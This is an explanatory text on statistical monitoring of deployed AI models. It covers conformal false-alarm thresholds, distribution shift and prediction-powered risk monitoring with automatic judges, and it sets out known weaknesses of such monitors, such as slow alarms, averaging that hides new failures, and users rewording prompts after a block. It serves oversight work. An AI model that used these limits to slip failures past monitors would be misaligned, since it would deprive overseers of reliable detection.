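Conformal methods use a modest number of checked outputs to set a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Suppose an operator collects 99 outputs known to be sound and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. If a new sound output comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, whether or not the score helps detect failures.

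The old and new outputs must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. This assumption fails when a new topic appears or when a user rewrites a prompt after seeing the last one blocked.

The 5% is also an average over possible sets of 99 outputs. With any one set, the actual false alarm rate will usually be between 2% and 9%. With 999 outputs and the fiftieth-highest score as the threshold, it will usually be between 4% and 6%. The 5% is an average over topics too, so some users could get far more false alarms than others.

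Blocking outputs requires a much stricter threshold. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the operator needs at least 1,999 sound outputs. With that minimum, the threshold is the highest score among them, so a single unnoticed failure in the collection could set it. Estimating how many failures the monitor will catch requires a separate sample of failures that are exchangeable with future ones.

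### Tracking the failure rate over time

An operator could watch the unlabelled scores for changes instead of checking more outputs, but the same change can occur with different failure rates, as under covariate shift and label shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded listening might fall because customers are losing interest, or because a database fault has replaced some records with zeros.

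One study used tabular customer data to test two ways of estimating a model's performance without new labels. The first method assumes that the customers have changed. Its average error in F1 was 0.01 when they had, but 0.16 when the records were faulty, which was worse than the 0.09 from assuming that performance hadn't changed. The second method assumes that the records are faulty. Its error was 0.05 when they were and 0.41 when the customers had changed. The study didn't test activations, but a shift in activations can also have several causes.

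Prediction-powered risk monitoring uses a small, steady supply of labels to correct a large number of automatic judgements. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the current failure rate as

$$\hat R = \eta\, J_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(Y_{\text{labelled}} - \eta\, J_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

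where $J$ is the failure rate according to an automatic judge, $Y$ is the true rate among the labelled outputs, and $\eta$ sets how much to rely on the judge. Suppose the judge marks 10% of a large unlabelled batch as failures. On a labelled sample it marks 8%, while people find 12%. With $\eta = 1$, the estimate is 10% plus the 4 points that the judge missed, or 14%. If the judge's verdicts have nothing to do with the truth, the best $\eta$ is zero, and only the labels count. The method learns $\eta$ from past data.

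The monitor averages these estimates from the start of deployment and computes a lower confidence bound on the average. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original failure rate by more than a chosen tolerance. If the true average never exceeds the original rate by more than that tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen level, which was 25% in most of the tests. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the judge is and however the data change, as long as the labelled and unlabelled outputs are random samples of the same traffic.

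The monitor has no matching guarantee of detecting a real decline, and it can be slow. In a test on a small question-answering model, each step supplied one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones, and the questions became harder at step 200. The average failure rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using the labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it came at about step 450. In a similar test on images, a method that used no new labels never raised an alarm.

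Averaging from the start can also hide a new problem behind a long good record. If the failure rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 333 steps to reach 10%.

The automatic judge can be something other than a language model. Zhang and colleagues also got a slightly earlier alarm by using the monitored model's own confidence. A label-free activation score, converted into a guess about each output, could also serve as the judge. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it would be fairly safe, because a bad score would delay the alarm without invalidating the guarantee.

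### Certifying that a model is safe

Prediction-powered monitoring tracks an average, so it can't certify individual outputs, and the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the failure rate is acceptable. The monitor from the start of this section has the same limitation. Suppose the operator checks all 575 alarms and finds 80 failures, then checks 500 random outputs from the 9,425 that raised no alarm and finds none. At 95% confidence, the unflagged outputs could contain as many as 56 failures, so the monitor may have caught anywhere from 59% to all of the failures.

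An operator doesn't need a monitor to show that fewer than 0.1% of outputs fail. Checking about 3,000 random outputs and finding no failures is enough, but the result applies only to the kind of traffic sampled. Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI added a similar caution about its tests of whether the model behaves as intended. It said that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.
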